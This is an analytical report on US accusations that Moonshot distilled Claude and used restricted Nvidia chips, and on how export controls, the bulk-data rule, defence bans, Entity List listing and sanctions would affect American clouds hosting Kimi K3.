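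The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations "entirely unfounded", according to *Anthropic Fable, Moonshot K3, and AI's growing 'industrial distillation' problem* (Nusca, 2026). On 27 July, China's Ministry of Commerce said the US had no actual evidence and was ignoring the "extremely short interval" between the releases of American and Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, 2026). The ministry also accused Washington of a double standard, saying it understood that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

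The ministry is right that the US government has not published evidence. Its point about timing is reasonable for the first stage of K3's training but much weaker for the last. It named no American company that had distilled a Chinese model, and even if some had, this would have no bearing on what Moonshot did. Many Chinese models are also free to download under licences that allow distillation, while Anthropic forbids Chinese companies to use Claude at all.

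Some Americans also doubt that distillation is theft. A month before Bessent's interview, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote that he found it "ironic" for AI companies to claim fair use when they train models on public data and then restrict distillation of those models. Nadella has an interest here too, as Microsoft sells models from many developers and was soon negotiating to host K3. In February Anthropic described the distillation campaigns as violations of its terms of service and regional restrictions, a narrower complaint than Bessent's accusations of theft and "counterfeit goods". Creating fraudulent accounts is dishonest, but that alone does not make the answers obtained through them stolen property.

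OpenAI was more cautious than the administration. Greg Brockman, one of its founders, told Bloomberg on the day of Kratsios's post that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's GPT models.

### The chips in Thailand

Kratsios's second accusation was that Moonshot "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House*). He said Moonshot had "likely" used them to train its models. The GB300 combines an ordinary Nvidia processor with chips from Blackwell, a line of AI chips that the US bars from sale to Chinese companies.

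The Commerce Department's export controls apply primarily to the seller. A company needs a licence to supply Blackwell chips to a Chinese firm, and making the sale in Thailand doesn't necessarily remove that requirement. According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), officials had spent months examining whether companies were using a loophole to ship advanced chips to Chinese firms' subsidiaries abroad, and a memo in May reaffirmed the ban on selling Blackwells to Chinese companies. If Moonshot bought GB300 servers through a Thai subsidiary or a middleman, the supplier probably broke the rules. Moonshot may have broken them too if it knew the sale was illegal.

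The accusation is stronger if Moonshot "acquired" the servers than if it only "accessed" them. A Thai data centre might have bought the servers lawfully and rented Moonshot time on them over the internet. In that case nobody would have sold a chip to a Chinese company, and it is much less clear that anyone broke the rules. In Chiacu's report for Reuters, the two parts of Kratsios's sentence refer to the same servers, which Moonshot acquired and used in Thailand. Kratsios's own words could also mean that Moonshot owned some servers in one place and rented others in Thailand.

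The press accounts of his post include no supplier, data centre, date or number of chips. He didn't explain how the government knew. Neither Nvidia nor Moonshot responded to requests for comment. Moonshot's statement about K3's architecture has no bearing on where the company got its chips.

The Information later reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including Blackwells. Two of them said Moonshot was looking for more chips to develop K3's successors, including a considerably larger model called Kimi K4. Kratsios was therefore probably right that Moonshot used the chips, but the reporting doesn't show whether Moonshot owned or rented them, and so whether anyone broke the law.

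DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, has faced the same accusation. In February a senior administration official said it had trained its latest model on Nvidia's most advanced chips, which Reuters described as a possible violation of export controls.

The accusations about chips and distillation can both be true, and Anthropic argues that they are connected, because a company needs advanced chips to use distilled answers at scale. But they are competing explanations of K3's success, because the more of its performance came from training a huge model on the best available chips, the less Moonshot needed Claude. Officials have not said how important they consider each accusation.

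Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the administration about the remedy. According to Stan, he argued that the US should embrace Chinese AI instead of banning it. He does not seem to have disputed that Moonshot used Blackwell chips or distilled Fable. Huang has a commercial reason for his view, since Nvidia sells the chips that K3's hosts need.

### The Commerce Department's investigation

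The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, is formally investigating whether Chinese companies such as Moonshot have gained access to advanced American chips. A spokesperson confirmed the investigation to The Information in the week of Kratsios's post. An administration official said discussions about putting Moonshot on the Entity List were preliminary.

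As of early December 2026 the bureau does not appear to have published any findings about Moonshot, and no indictment over the Thai servers is publicly known. Nor does there seem to be a published technical analysis that links K3 to Fable. The public evidence for each part of the accusations varies a good deal:

| Claim | Public evidence | How well supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot distilled earlier Claude models | Anthropic's count of 3.4 million exchanges and its account of how it traced them | Fairly well, though Anthropic has not released its records |
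| Moonshot used Fable's answers to train K3 | Kratsios's statement, and about 18 days in which it was possible | Asserted |
| Distillation explains much of K3's performance | None | Unknown |
| Moonshot trained K3 on Blackwell chips | Kratsios's statement and The Information's three unnamed sources | Probably true |
| Someone broke export rules to supply the chips | Kratsios's statement | Asserted, with no supplier named |

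The government may have much better evidence than it has released, and it can act without releasing it. Just Security notes that the government bases sanctions and Entity List decisions on undisclosed records, which often include classified intelligence. The government could therefore blacklist Moonshot without its partners, Amazon and the other clouds, ever learning whether it had bought or rented the servers in Thailand.

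## Does any current US rule forbid an American cloud to host a Chinese model?

No US rule in force in early December 2026 appears to forbid Amazon, Microsoft or Google from running Kimi K3 and selling access to it. Export controls mainly govern what leaves the country, whereas K3 came from China and anyone can download it. The Justice Department restricts the personal data that American companies may let Moonshot see, so a cloud's compliance depends largely on what data access it agrees to give Moonshot. Federal law bans some Chinese AI outright, but only for parts of the government and their contractors, and the developer it names is DeepSeek.

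The government could change this quickly by putting Moonshot on the Entity List, imposing blocking sanctions or using the ICTS rules, which let the Commerce Department restrict technology linked to foreign adversaries.

### Export controls and published weights

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover all items in the United States, even foreign goods passing through, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. A copy of K3 on an Amazon server in Virginia would seem to be such an item. But the regulations exclude published software and information. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* defines these as material the public can get "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example from a website open to everyone. Moonshot put K3's weights on such a website, Hugging Face, in July.

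Moonshot's licence creates a small doubt because it requires large hosting companies to sign a separate agreement, which a strict official might call a restriction on dissemination. That argument looks weak, since the licence lets anyone pass on copies of the weights and limits only one kind of business use. The Commerce Department does not seem to have ruled on the question.

Even if the department took the strict view, a cloud could probably still host K3 for Americans. An item subject to the regulations usually needs a licence only when somebody exports it, and then only if the regulations require one for that item, destination or user. When a hospital in Ohio sends a prompt to a server in Virginia, the weights stay in Virginia. A customer in Germany would receive K3's answers over the internet, but not the weights.

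The United States has made one export rule specifically about AI model weights, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It added a control for what the Bureau of Industry and Security called "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". Open-weight models were exempt, according to the law firm Jenner & Block in *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and planned to rescind it. A year later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the rule was still legally in effect because the department had not completed the rescission. GAO also concluded, in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule that the department had to submit to Congress. The rule's legal status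 could matter to American developers of closed models, but it makes little difference to K3, which would be exempt even if the rule were enforced.

The accusations about Moonshot's chips also do not seem to change the legal status of its weights. If somebody illegally supplied the servers in Thailand, the violation concerned the servers. General Prohibition 10 bars companies from using or servicing an item they know was exported illegally, so it could apply to a contractor who repaired those machines. The regulations also cover some foreign products made with American technology, but the exclusion for published software applies to those products as well.

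### Which parts of a deal could need an export licence?

Amazon could run into export controls if it gave Moonshot code or technical details as well as money. Running a model as large as K3 efficiently takes a lot of engineering, and Amazon might write unpublished code to split the model across its chips. Sending that code to Beijing would be an export, and so would explaining unpublished technical details to a Moonshot engineer on a video call.

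Whether Amazon needed a licence would depend on what it sent. The Commerce Department keeps a list of controlled items. Anything subject to the regulations but not on the list is classed as EAR99 and can usually be sent to an ordinary Chinese company without a licence. Code that only makes K3 answer faster might well fall into this category. Amazon also designs AI chips, and sending design details of an advanced one would be much riskier. An engineer could safely send Moonshot a chip's public manual, but would need a lawyer's advice before sending internal documents.

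Modified weights could also need checking. Moonshot published K3's original weights, but if Amazon trained the model further on its own material and kept the result private, sending the new weights to Moonshot would be an export of an unpublished item. The same would be true if Moonshot gave Amazon a closed model to host and Amazon later sent back an improved copy at Moonshot's request.

The regulations do not cover ordinary business records, because such records fall outside the definition of "technology", which broadly means the know-how needed to develop, produce or use an item. Amazon can therefore send Moonshot an invoice or a monthly count of tokens without an export licence.

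Moonshot might also want computing time as part of a deal. The AI Diffusion Rule included a "red flag" for clouds that help train a controlled model for a company headquartered in certain countries, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*. When the Commerce Department stopped enforcing the rule, it also issued a policy statement on chips used to train AI models, according to the law firm Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. A cloud that rented chips to Moonshot to train K3's successor would have to consider these questions about training, which do not arise when Amazon uses its own chips to answer an American customer's prompts.

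### The Justice Department's rule on bulk data

The rule most relevant to the Moonshot talks is about personal data. It took effect in April 2025 as Part 202 of Title 28 of the Code of Federal Regulations and was still in the code in July 2026. The government worries that China and other adversaries could buy large collections of data about Americans and use them for blackmail or espionage. According to the Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), no earlier federal rule comprehensively covered this kind of commercial access.

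The rule restricts deals that give a "covered person" access to bulk sensitive data about Americans. Any foreign company with its principal place of business in China is a covered person. Moonshot is based in Beijing, so it qualifies even if the government hasn't listed it or proved any wrongdoing. A foreign company at least half owned by Moonshot would also qualify, so Amazon could not avoid the rule by signing with a wholly owned Moonshot subsidiary in Singapore.

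An American subsidiary would not automatically be a covered person, but using one to pass data to Beijing would count as evasion, which the rule also prohibits. Similarly, the department says a Chinese resident visiting the United States normally counts as an American under the rule, but a company can't fly someone in just to collect the data. Amazon therefore couldn't avoid the restriction by inviting a Moonshot engineer to Seattle to read prompts.

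Data becomes "bulk" when it covers enough Americans. The Department of Justice's *Data Security Program* (2025) lists the thresholds:

| Kind of data | Threshold over 12 months |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Other data from large-scale biological analysis, such as a person's proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and voice prints | 1,000 people |
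| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Linked personal identifiers, such as a name with a Social Security number | 100,000 people |

If a collection combines several kinds of data, the lowest applicable threshold applies. The rule still covers data that has been encrypted or had names removed. No minimum applies to certain government-related data, such as precise locations at listed military sites or personal data that a seller markets as belonging to federal employees.

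Above these thresholds, the rule prohibits data brokerage with a covered person, which means selling data, licensing access to it or making a similar commercial deal. It also prohibits giving a covered person bulk genomic and related biological data under any type of agreement it covers. Other agreements with vendors, employees and investors are "restricted", which means an American company may enter into them if it meets federal security requirements and the associated duties on checks, audits and records.

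A hosting deal could fall into either category. Moonshot supplies Amazon with a model for payment, which looks like a vendor agreement. If the contract also let Moonshot's engineers read prompts to fix faults, and the prompts contained bulk data, Amazon would have to meet the security requirements. If Moonshot took 20% of the revenue instead of 30% in exchange for customers' prompts to train its next model, the deal would look much more like a sale of data. A promise to use the data responsibly would not make it legal.

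As far as is publicly known, the department has not applied the rule to a deal like this, but one of its own examples is fairly close. In it, a Chinese university gives an American researcher a grant on condition that the researcher shares health and biological data about Americans. The department calls this data brokerage because the researcher hands over the data in return for a financial benefit. A discount on the revenue share would also be a financial benefit.

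If Moonshot has no access to customers' data, the rule generally does not apply. When a hospital sends records to Amazon, both parties are American, even if the model that reads the records was made in China. Paying Moonshot does not change this. The department stresses that its rule is narrower than sanctions and leaves Americans free to do other business with covered persons.

### Two kinds of audit log

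The bulk-data rule gives Amazon a strong reason to settle the disputes over data access and token audits in a particular way.

Suppose eleven American clinics use K3 on Bedrock to summarise medical records, and each sends in the records of 1,000 different patients over a year. Moonshot wants to check that Amazon is paying it the right share.

Amazon could give Moonshot a log with one line per request, showing the date, the price and the number of new input, cached input and output tokens. Moonshot could add up the charges and calculate its share. The log would contain nothing about any patient, so the bulk-data rule would not apply however many lines it had.

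If each line also contained the prompt and K3's answer, the log would hold health data about 11,000 Americans. No single clinic came close to the threshold of 10,000, but the rule adds up everything that one American company gives one covered person over 12 months. Here the company is Amazon and the covered person is Moonshot, so the log would count as bulk data, even with the patients' names deleted.

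Amazon could perhaps still share the prompts under a vendor agreement if it met the security requirements, which include masking and encryption. But Moonshot would then see only part of the text, and the log would be little more useful for an audit than the token counts. If even one customer, such as a laboratory, had sent in genomic data on 100 Americans, Amazon could not share that data with Moonshot at all without a special licence from the department.

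A log of token counts could become covered data if it also identified the people who made the requests. Account names and internet addresses are on the department's list of identifiers, and a log that links them can be covered once it includes 100,000 Americans. There is an exception for some identifiers that companies need to provide network services, but it is not obvious that the exception would cover a billing audit. Leaving all the identifiers out would be simpler, since Moonshot does not need them to calculate its share.

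Moonshot would still have to trust Amazon's counts unless an outside auditor certified them. The rule would generally not apply to requests that an American auditor examined on Amazon's systems, as long as the auditor gave Moonshot only the totals.

Amazon probably couldn't defend itself by claiming it didn't know what was in the prompts, because the rule applies to companies that know or reasonably should know what they are doing. The department excuses some cloud providers whose customers misuse data without the provider's knowledge, but in its examples the customer decides who gets access. If Amazon itself gave Moonshot a year of prompts from clinics, it should have expected them to contain medical records.

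### Data that the rule does not protect

The bulk-data rule offers little protection for the work K3 does best. It excludes data that does not relate to an individual and specifically excludes trade secrets. If a car company used K3 to improve its brake software, Amazon could give Moonshot the entire program without breaking this rule. The company would have to rely on its contract with Amazon, on trade-secret law and, if the code was sensitive enough, on export controls.

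Smaller collections of personal data can also fall outside the Justice Department's rule. A log with the medical records of 9,000 Americans and no other sensitive data would be below the threshold. The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024 might cover some of these cases. It bars data brokers from providing sensitive personal data to foreign adversaries or companies they control, and it covers private communications, which the rule does not list. But it applies only to third-party data brokers, and it is doubtful that a cloud running a model for its customers would count as one.

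The rule could also affect customers who train their own versions of K3, because a model can sometimes repeat parts of its training data. The Justice Department gives the example of an American subsidiary that trains a chatbot on bulk health data and licenses the chatbot to its Chinese parent, which could extract the data by questioning it. The department treats this as prohibited data brokerage. By the same reasoning, a hospital group that trained K3 on its patients' records might break the rule by selling Moonshot the improved weights, even if it never sent Moonshot the records.

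### Government bans on Chinese AI

The strictest limits on Chinese AI restrict who may use it. The most important is section 1532 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which Congress passed in December 2025. It required the Defense Department to remove "covered artificial intelligence" from its systems within 30 days. It also forbids contractors to use such AI on their contracts with the department.

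The mandatory ban in section 1532, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, covers AI from DeepSeek, from its parent, the Chinese investment firm High Flyer, and from companies that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it has at least a 20% stake. Moonshot's known investors do not include High Flyer, so K3 does not appear to be covered. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) describes the ban more broadly than the law does, as applying to AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea in general, and the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* uses similar wording.

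A weaker provision covers other AI companies domiciled in China, including Moonshot. Congress told the Secretary of Defense to consider issuing guidance to remove their AI if the Secretary finds that it poses a national security risk. If the Secretary issued such guidance for K3, contractors would automatically have to stop using it for the department's work too. A contractor therefore needs to check the department's current guidance and its own contract as well as the law.

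The ban on contractors applies to particular work rather than to everything a company does. An aerospace company that builds both airliners and fighter jets could use DeepSeek to write software for the airliners, but could not use it on the fighter contract. The Secretary can grant exceptions for research, testing, intelligence or essential missions.

The ban covers any AI that DeepSeek developed, wherever it runs, so a military contractor cannot use DeepSeek's own website or a copy of its model on Amazon's servers in Virginia. If the Secretary extended the ban to Moonshot, contractors could not use K3 on an American cloud either.

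The same act required the intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems, according to Legis1. The law firm Freshfields says that the act's limits also apply to these agencies' contractors, and that companies need to check who developed and owns the AI they use.

Section 1532 does not cover civilian agencies such as the Department of Education. No law in force appears to bar all of them from using K3, but each agency can decide what its staff may install or buy. Parts of the Commerce Department reportedly told employees in 2025 not to use DeepSeek on government devices.

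Several states, including Texas, New York and Virginia, also barred DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025. Their original orders did not name Moonshot, but states can add companies later, so a state employee would have to check the current list. An order against an app may not clearly cover a model that runs on an American cloud, because the employee would never open the developer's app or website.

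| Restriction | Does it name Moonshot? | Does it apply to contractors? |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department, mandatory ban | No, only DeepSeek and High Flyer | Yes, for work on the department's contracts |
| Defense Department, optional guidance | No, but it could include Moonshot | Yes, if the Secretary issues it |
| Intelligence agencies | No, DeepSeek | Yes, according to Freshfields |
| Texas, New York and Virginia, early 2025 | No, DeepSeek and some other Chinese apps | Depends on the state's order |

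None of these restrictions stops an ordinary private company from using K3 for its own business, or stops Amazon from selling it to one.

### Could a revenue share count as an investment?

The United States also restricts some American investments in Chinese technology. The Treasury Department's outbound investment rules (31 CFR Part 850) prohibit some AI investments and only require investors to notify the Treasury of others. Moonshot would certainly count as Chinese, because the definition in CustomsMobile's *§ 850.221* includes any company with its headquarters or principal place of business in a country of concern.

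An ordinary revenue share is nonetheless probably not an investment under these rules, which mainly cover Americans buying shares in a Chinese company, making loans with the features of shares, or setting up a joint venture. Amazon would pay Moonshot a share of its revenue from K3 in return for using the model, and would own no part of Moonshot.

The details of the contract could change this answer. Amazon might pay Moonshot $200 million in advance, with the right to convert any amount not recovered from K3's earnings into Moonshot shares. Or the companies might form a joint venture to develop the next model. Both arrangements would need careful review under the Treasury's rules. Those rules would more clearly apply to a US fund that bought shares in Moonshot's latest private funding round.

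In the fiscal 2026 defence act, Congress added restrictions on outbound investment in AI and other technologies, so lawyers negotiating a long contract would also have to watch how the Treasury implements them. There is no obvious sign that Congress meant to treat an ordinary software licence as an investment.

### What customers may do in December 2026

A private American company may buy access to K3 from Amazon or run the downloaded weights on rented chips. A hospital may send patient records to K3 on Amazon Bedrock if it complies with the usual health privacy laws, but it should get a written commitment that Amazon will not give Moonshot access to the records. If the hospital used Moonshot's own service instead, it would have a vendor agreement with a covered person. It would then have to meet the Justice Department's security requirements if it sent the records of 10,000 patients in a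 year.

Whether a government customer may use K3 depends on the agency. A civilian agency may use it if the agency's own policies and security approvals allow it. The Defense Department and its contractors may use K3 under the mandatory part of section 1532, unless the Secretary has issued guidance against it or a contract forbids it. A state agency must follow its state's list.

Federal agencies also can't count on the bulk-data rule to protect the information they send. The Justice Department exempted official US government business, including contractors' work, from the rule's main prohibitions and restrictions. An agency that wanted to keep Moonshot from seeing its employees' prompts would have to put that in its contract with the cloud provider.

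## What would blacklisting or sanctioning Moonshot do to a hosting deal?

If the US put Moonshot on the Entity List, Amazon could still sell access to Kimi K3 and pay Moonshot its share, because the list restricts what companies may supply to Moonshot but does not in itself forbid them to buy from it. Blocking sanctions would stop the payments and very probably end the service on Bedrock. Bessent threatened Chinese developers with both measures in July 2026, but as of early December the government does not appear to have imposed either on Moonshot.

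### How a company gets onto the Entity List

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes the list, but a group of departments, the End-User Review Committee, decides who goes on it. Commerce chairs the committee, State, Defense and Energy have permanent seats, and the Treasury takes part "where appropriate". BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* sets out the procedure:

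1. A member department proposes a company to the chair, who circulates the proposal.
2. The committee votes within 30 days, unless all the members agree to wait. A majority is enough to add a company.
3. A department that dislikes the result can take it to a more senior committee, then to a review board and finally to the President.
4. After a final decision, BIS drafts the entry and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

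BIS can add a company to the list without first asking for public comments, and the entry can take effect the day it appears. Removal is harder because it needs a unanimous committee vote. A company can ask to be removed, but it stays on the list while the committee considers the request.

BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* lets the committee blacklist a company if there is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that it has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The committee doesn't have to prove that the company broke any law. One of the regulation's examples is conduct that creates a risk of violating export rules. If officials have records of Moonshot using restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand, they could probably meet this standard without establishing whether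 it bought or rented the servers, or proving anything about Claude.

Each entry specifies which items need a licence and how BIS will treat applications. Many entries cover everything subject to the export regulations, including ordinary goods and software that most Chinese companies can buy without a licence. The most common policy is a "presumption of denial", which means a supplier should expect a refusal.

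BIS can also act without using the list, by writing to a company such as Amazon to require a licence for particular exports to Moonshot. The public might not learn of such a letter unless the company disclosed it.

### Buying from a listed company

BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025) say that a listing does not prohibit purchases from the company and that BIS has no authority over imports. The licence requirement applies when the listed company is a party to an export, for example as the buyer, recipient or end user. Moonshot has none of these roles when a hospital in Ohio pays Amazon to use K3.

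After BIS listed Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, in 2019, Americans could still pay it for goods they had received. A listing "does not impose limitations on payments between parties", according to BIS's *Huawei Entity List Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2020). Americans could also import Huawei phones, but they needed a licence to send a broken one back to Huawei for repair.

Amazon would still have to make extra checks, because BIS treats any transaction with a listed company as a "red flag". A bank may transfer money to such a company, but it breaks the rules if it knowingly finances an illegal export. Some banks might refuse to handle Amazon's payments to Moonshot, even though the payments were legal, because the small fee was not worth the trouble.

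### The case of Zhipu

The best evidence of how a listing would affect K3 comes from Zhipu, the Beijing company that makes the GLM models and is known abroad as Z.ai. BIS added Zhipu and nine related companies to the Entity List in January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). The rule required a licence for all items subject to the export regulations, with a presumption that applications would be denied. It took effect at once, although shipments already on their way had about a month to arrive.

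BIS gave its reason in one sentence, saying the companies advanced China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. It published no evidence with the rule. The government could presumably list Moonshot with an equally short explanation.

Almost thirteen months later, AWS added GLM 4.7 and a smaller version, GLM 4.7 Flash, to Bedrock as fully managed models. Zhipu was still on the list, and a November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party continued to describe it as listed. BIS does not seem to have objected publicly to Amazon's service.

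This is good evidence that an American cloud can host a blacklisted company's model, but it does not show that the cloud can pay the company. Zhipu released GLM 4.7 under a permissive licence, so Amazon probably owes it nothing. What BIS told Huawei's customers is the best evidence on payments. No big American cloud is known to have shared revenue with a blacklisted AI developer, and Amazon might fear the reaction in Congress even if its lawyers were satisfied.

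### What a listing would make harder

Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would mainly affect technical support. Suppose K3 starts giving garbled answers to very long prompts, but only on Amazon's servers. Amazon could tell Moonshot about the problem, and Moonshot's engineers could suggest a fix. But they might ask to see the unpublished code that splits the model across Amazon's chips. Amazon may well be able to send that code without a licence today. If Moonshot were listed under the same terms as Zhipu, Amazon would need a licence and would probably not get one.

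Even if Moonshot's engineers flew to Seattle, BIS could treat showing them Amazon's code as an export, because they would work for a listed company. Amazon could instead publish the code on an open website, since the regulations do not cover published software, but Microsoft and Google could then use it too.

Moonshot could send Amazon an improved version of K3, or Amazon could download one, because both are imports. But if Amazon trained the model further and kept the new weights private, it would need a licence to send those weights to Moonshot. The rule on Huawei phones is much the same.

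The effect would also depend on whether BIS named Moonshot's Cayman Islands holding company, its Chinese operating company or both. According to the FAQs, a listing does not automatically cover a company's legally separate parents and subsidiaries, although a subsidiary may not act as a front. In September 2025, BIS introduced a stricter rule that also covered companies at least half owned by listed ones, but it suspended the rule that November for a year. Unless BIS has extended the suspension, the rule applies again.

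The greater harm to Moonshot might come outside the hosting deals. It already can't legally buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence. A listing like Zhipu's would also cut it off from less advanced American hardware and ordinary commercial software, which could slow its work on K3's successors. Amazon would lose little at first, but Moonshot might later have fewer new models to offer it.

### What blocking sanctions would do

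To impose blocking sanctions, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control puts a company on its list of Specially Designated Nationals. This freezes any of the company's property that is in the United States or held by Americans, and bars Americans from nearly all dealings with the company. The sanctions also cover any company at least half owned by the target, so Amazon could not avoid them by paying a Moonshot subsidiary.

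A company can be on both lists. Since March 2024, BIS has applied broader export restrictions to companies that the Treasury has sanctioned under certain programmes (BIS, 2024), so a blocked company may also find it harder to buy American goods.

Most such sanctions are based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the President block foreign property after declaring a national emergency over a serious threat from abroad. President Obama declared one over cyberattacks in 2015. His order, which later presidents have amended, covers cyber theft of trade secrets that poses a significant threat to national security or the economy. The Treasury could try to use the order against Moonshot, or the President could sign a new one specifically for distillation.

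Congress passed a more specific law in December 2022, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. It directs the President to identify foreign companies that have knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft of American trade secrets. The theft must also have contributed, or be reasonably likely to contribute, to a significant threat to US national security, foreign policy or the economy.

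The President must then choose at least five of twelve penalties. These include blocking sanctions, an Entity List entry, a ban on government contracts, limits on loans from American banks and a ban on executives entering the country. The President could therefore punish Moonshot for theft under this law without blocking sanctions, leaving Amazon free to pay it.

### Does distillation count as stealing a trade secret?

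Both the 2015 order and the 2022 law would require the government to identify a trade secret that Moonshot took. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Claude's weights fit this description well, but nobody has publicly accused Moonshot of taking them. Moonshot is accused of collecting Claude's answers, which are hard to consider secret because Anthropic sells them to anyone it accepts as a customer.

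The government would have a better case if it relied on Claude's reasoning traces, which Anthropic accused Moonshot of trying to reconstruct. The full traces look much more like a secret if Anthropic hides them from customers.

How Moonshot got the information would also matter. American trade-secret law allows reverse engineering, or studying a product to work out how it was made, and Moonshot could argue that it did only this. But the law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret, and Anthropic says Moonshot used fraudulent accounts. No court seems to have decided whether using such accounts would make large-scale distillation a theft of trade secrets.

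An Entity List entry would be easier to justify than sanctions, because the committee needs only reasonable cause to believe that Moonshot acted against American interests. But it would affect the hosting deals less.

### Where $30 would go

Suppose a customer spends $100 on K3 through Bedrock in November, and Amazon's contract gives Moonshot 30%, the largest share Moonshot is known to have asked for. At the end of the month Amazon owes Moonshot $30.

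If the government does nothing, Amazon pays the $30 and keeps $70 to cover its chips, electricity and profit.

If BIS puts Moonshot on the Entity List on 1 December, Amazon can still pay the $30. It can also sell the customer another $100 of K3 in December and pay Moonshot another $30. It doesn't need a licence for either payment, though its bank may ask more questions.

If the Treasury blocks Moonshot on 1 December instead, Amazon still owes the $30 from November but can't pay it. Amazon would normally have to put the money into a frozen account at an American bank and report this to the Treasury. The money would still belong to Moonshot, which could not withdraw it unless the Treasury gave permission or lifted the sanctions.

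Amazon would have to stop selling K3 unless the Treasury gave permission, because carrying out its contract would be a forbidden dealing with Moonshot even if Amazon froze another $30 in December. The Treasury often allows companies a few weeks to wind down existing business, which would give the customer time to move to another model.

| | No listing | Entity List entry | Blocking sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
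| Moonshot's $30 | Amazon pays it | Amazon may still pay it | Amazon must freeze it |
| Weights Amazon already holds | Amazon may keep selling access | Amazon may keep selling access | Amazon must stop, unless the Treasury gives permission |
| Technical support | Ordinary export rules apply | Moonshot may advise Amazon, but Amazon needs a licence to send unpublished code | Must stop |
| New versions of K3 | Amazon may accept them | Amazon may accept them, but needs a licence to send back private improvements | Amazon may not take them under its contract |

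The table assumes that BIS would use the same terms for Moonshot as for Zhipu. BIS could instead write a narrower entry covering only some items, and Amazon might then still be able to send Moonshot ordinary software.

### Could a cloud keep serving the weights it already holds?

Amazon would still be technically able to run K3 after either measure, because Moonshot has no obvious way to switch off the copies on Amazon's servers.

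Adding Moonshot to the Entity List would not require Amazon to delete Kimi K3's weights or stop using them. Amazon would not be supplying anything to Moonshot by running the model for its own customers, as it does with GLM 4.7, another Chinese model.

Under blocking sanctions, Amazon would very probably have to stop selling K3, because it does so under an agreement with Moonshot. It could not end the agreement and rely on Moonshot's public licence instead, since that licence requires Amazon to have an agreement with Moonshot. Amazon might ask the Treasury for permission to continue without paying Moonshot, but Moonshot could then accuse it of infringing the licence.

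The position of a bank that runs the free weights on rented servers is less clear. The bank owes Moonshot nothing and has never signed a contract with it. But it uses K3 under a licence from Moonshot, and the Treasury's definition of property is broad enough to include copyrights and licences, so a strict official could argue that using the model counts as dealing in Moonshot's property.

The Treasury faced a similar question in 2022 after it sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hid the origin of cryptocurrency. The department told Americans that they could still copy the service's open-source code and post it online, as long as they did not use it in a prohibited transaction. This suggests that the bank could at least keep and study its copy of K3, but it doesn't settle whether the bank could use the model in its daily business.

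The emergency powers law also exempts "informational materials", such as books and films, from some restrictions, and somebody would probably argue that published weights qualify. Unless the Treasury issued guidance, many companies would stop using K3 to be safe, possibly including American businesses that had never paid Moonshot.

Amazon can prepare for blacklisting or sanctions in its contract with Moonshot. It could pay Moonshot every month so that it never owes much, keep the right to end the deal as soon as the government acts, and avoid promising to share unpublished code. It isn't known whether the contract has such terms. A customer can also prepare by testing its software with a second model before it needs one.

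### Why the government has held back

Before it threatened Moonshot, the administration had already left a much larger set of listings unpublished. In 2025 the interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) summarises a June 2026 Reuters report that the administration had not gone ahead because it was wary of raising tensions with Beijing.

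The committee's final decision clears BIS to publish an entry, but the procedure sets no deadline for publication. The administration could therefore leave the approved entries unpublished without overturning the committee's vote. The committee could have approved Moonshot too without anyone outside the government knowing, although officials described the discussions in July as preliminary.

The accusations against DeepSeek were at least as serious as those against Moonshot. According to Stan, a senior State Department official had told Reuters that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations. If the administration was prepared to delay listing DeepSeek for diplomatic reasons, it might delay listing Moonshot too.

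In November 2025, BIS suspended its rule on companies half owned by listed ones as part of a truce in which China suspended new controls on rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. A new round of listings could put that kind of bargain at risk.

The administration still blacklisted some Chinese companies. In *China accuses US of ignoring Trump, Xi rapport and targeting Chinese firms*, Seth (2026) reported in July that Beijing had protested after the US blacklisted more than 60 of them, saying this ignored the goodwill from a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in May. American officials therefore knew how China was likely to respond when they threatened Moonshot less than two weeks later. In *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, Yu (2026) warned at the time that the dispute could damage US-Chinese cooperation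 on AI.

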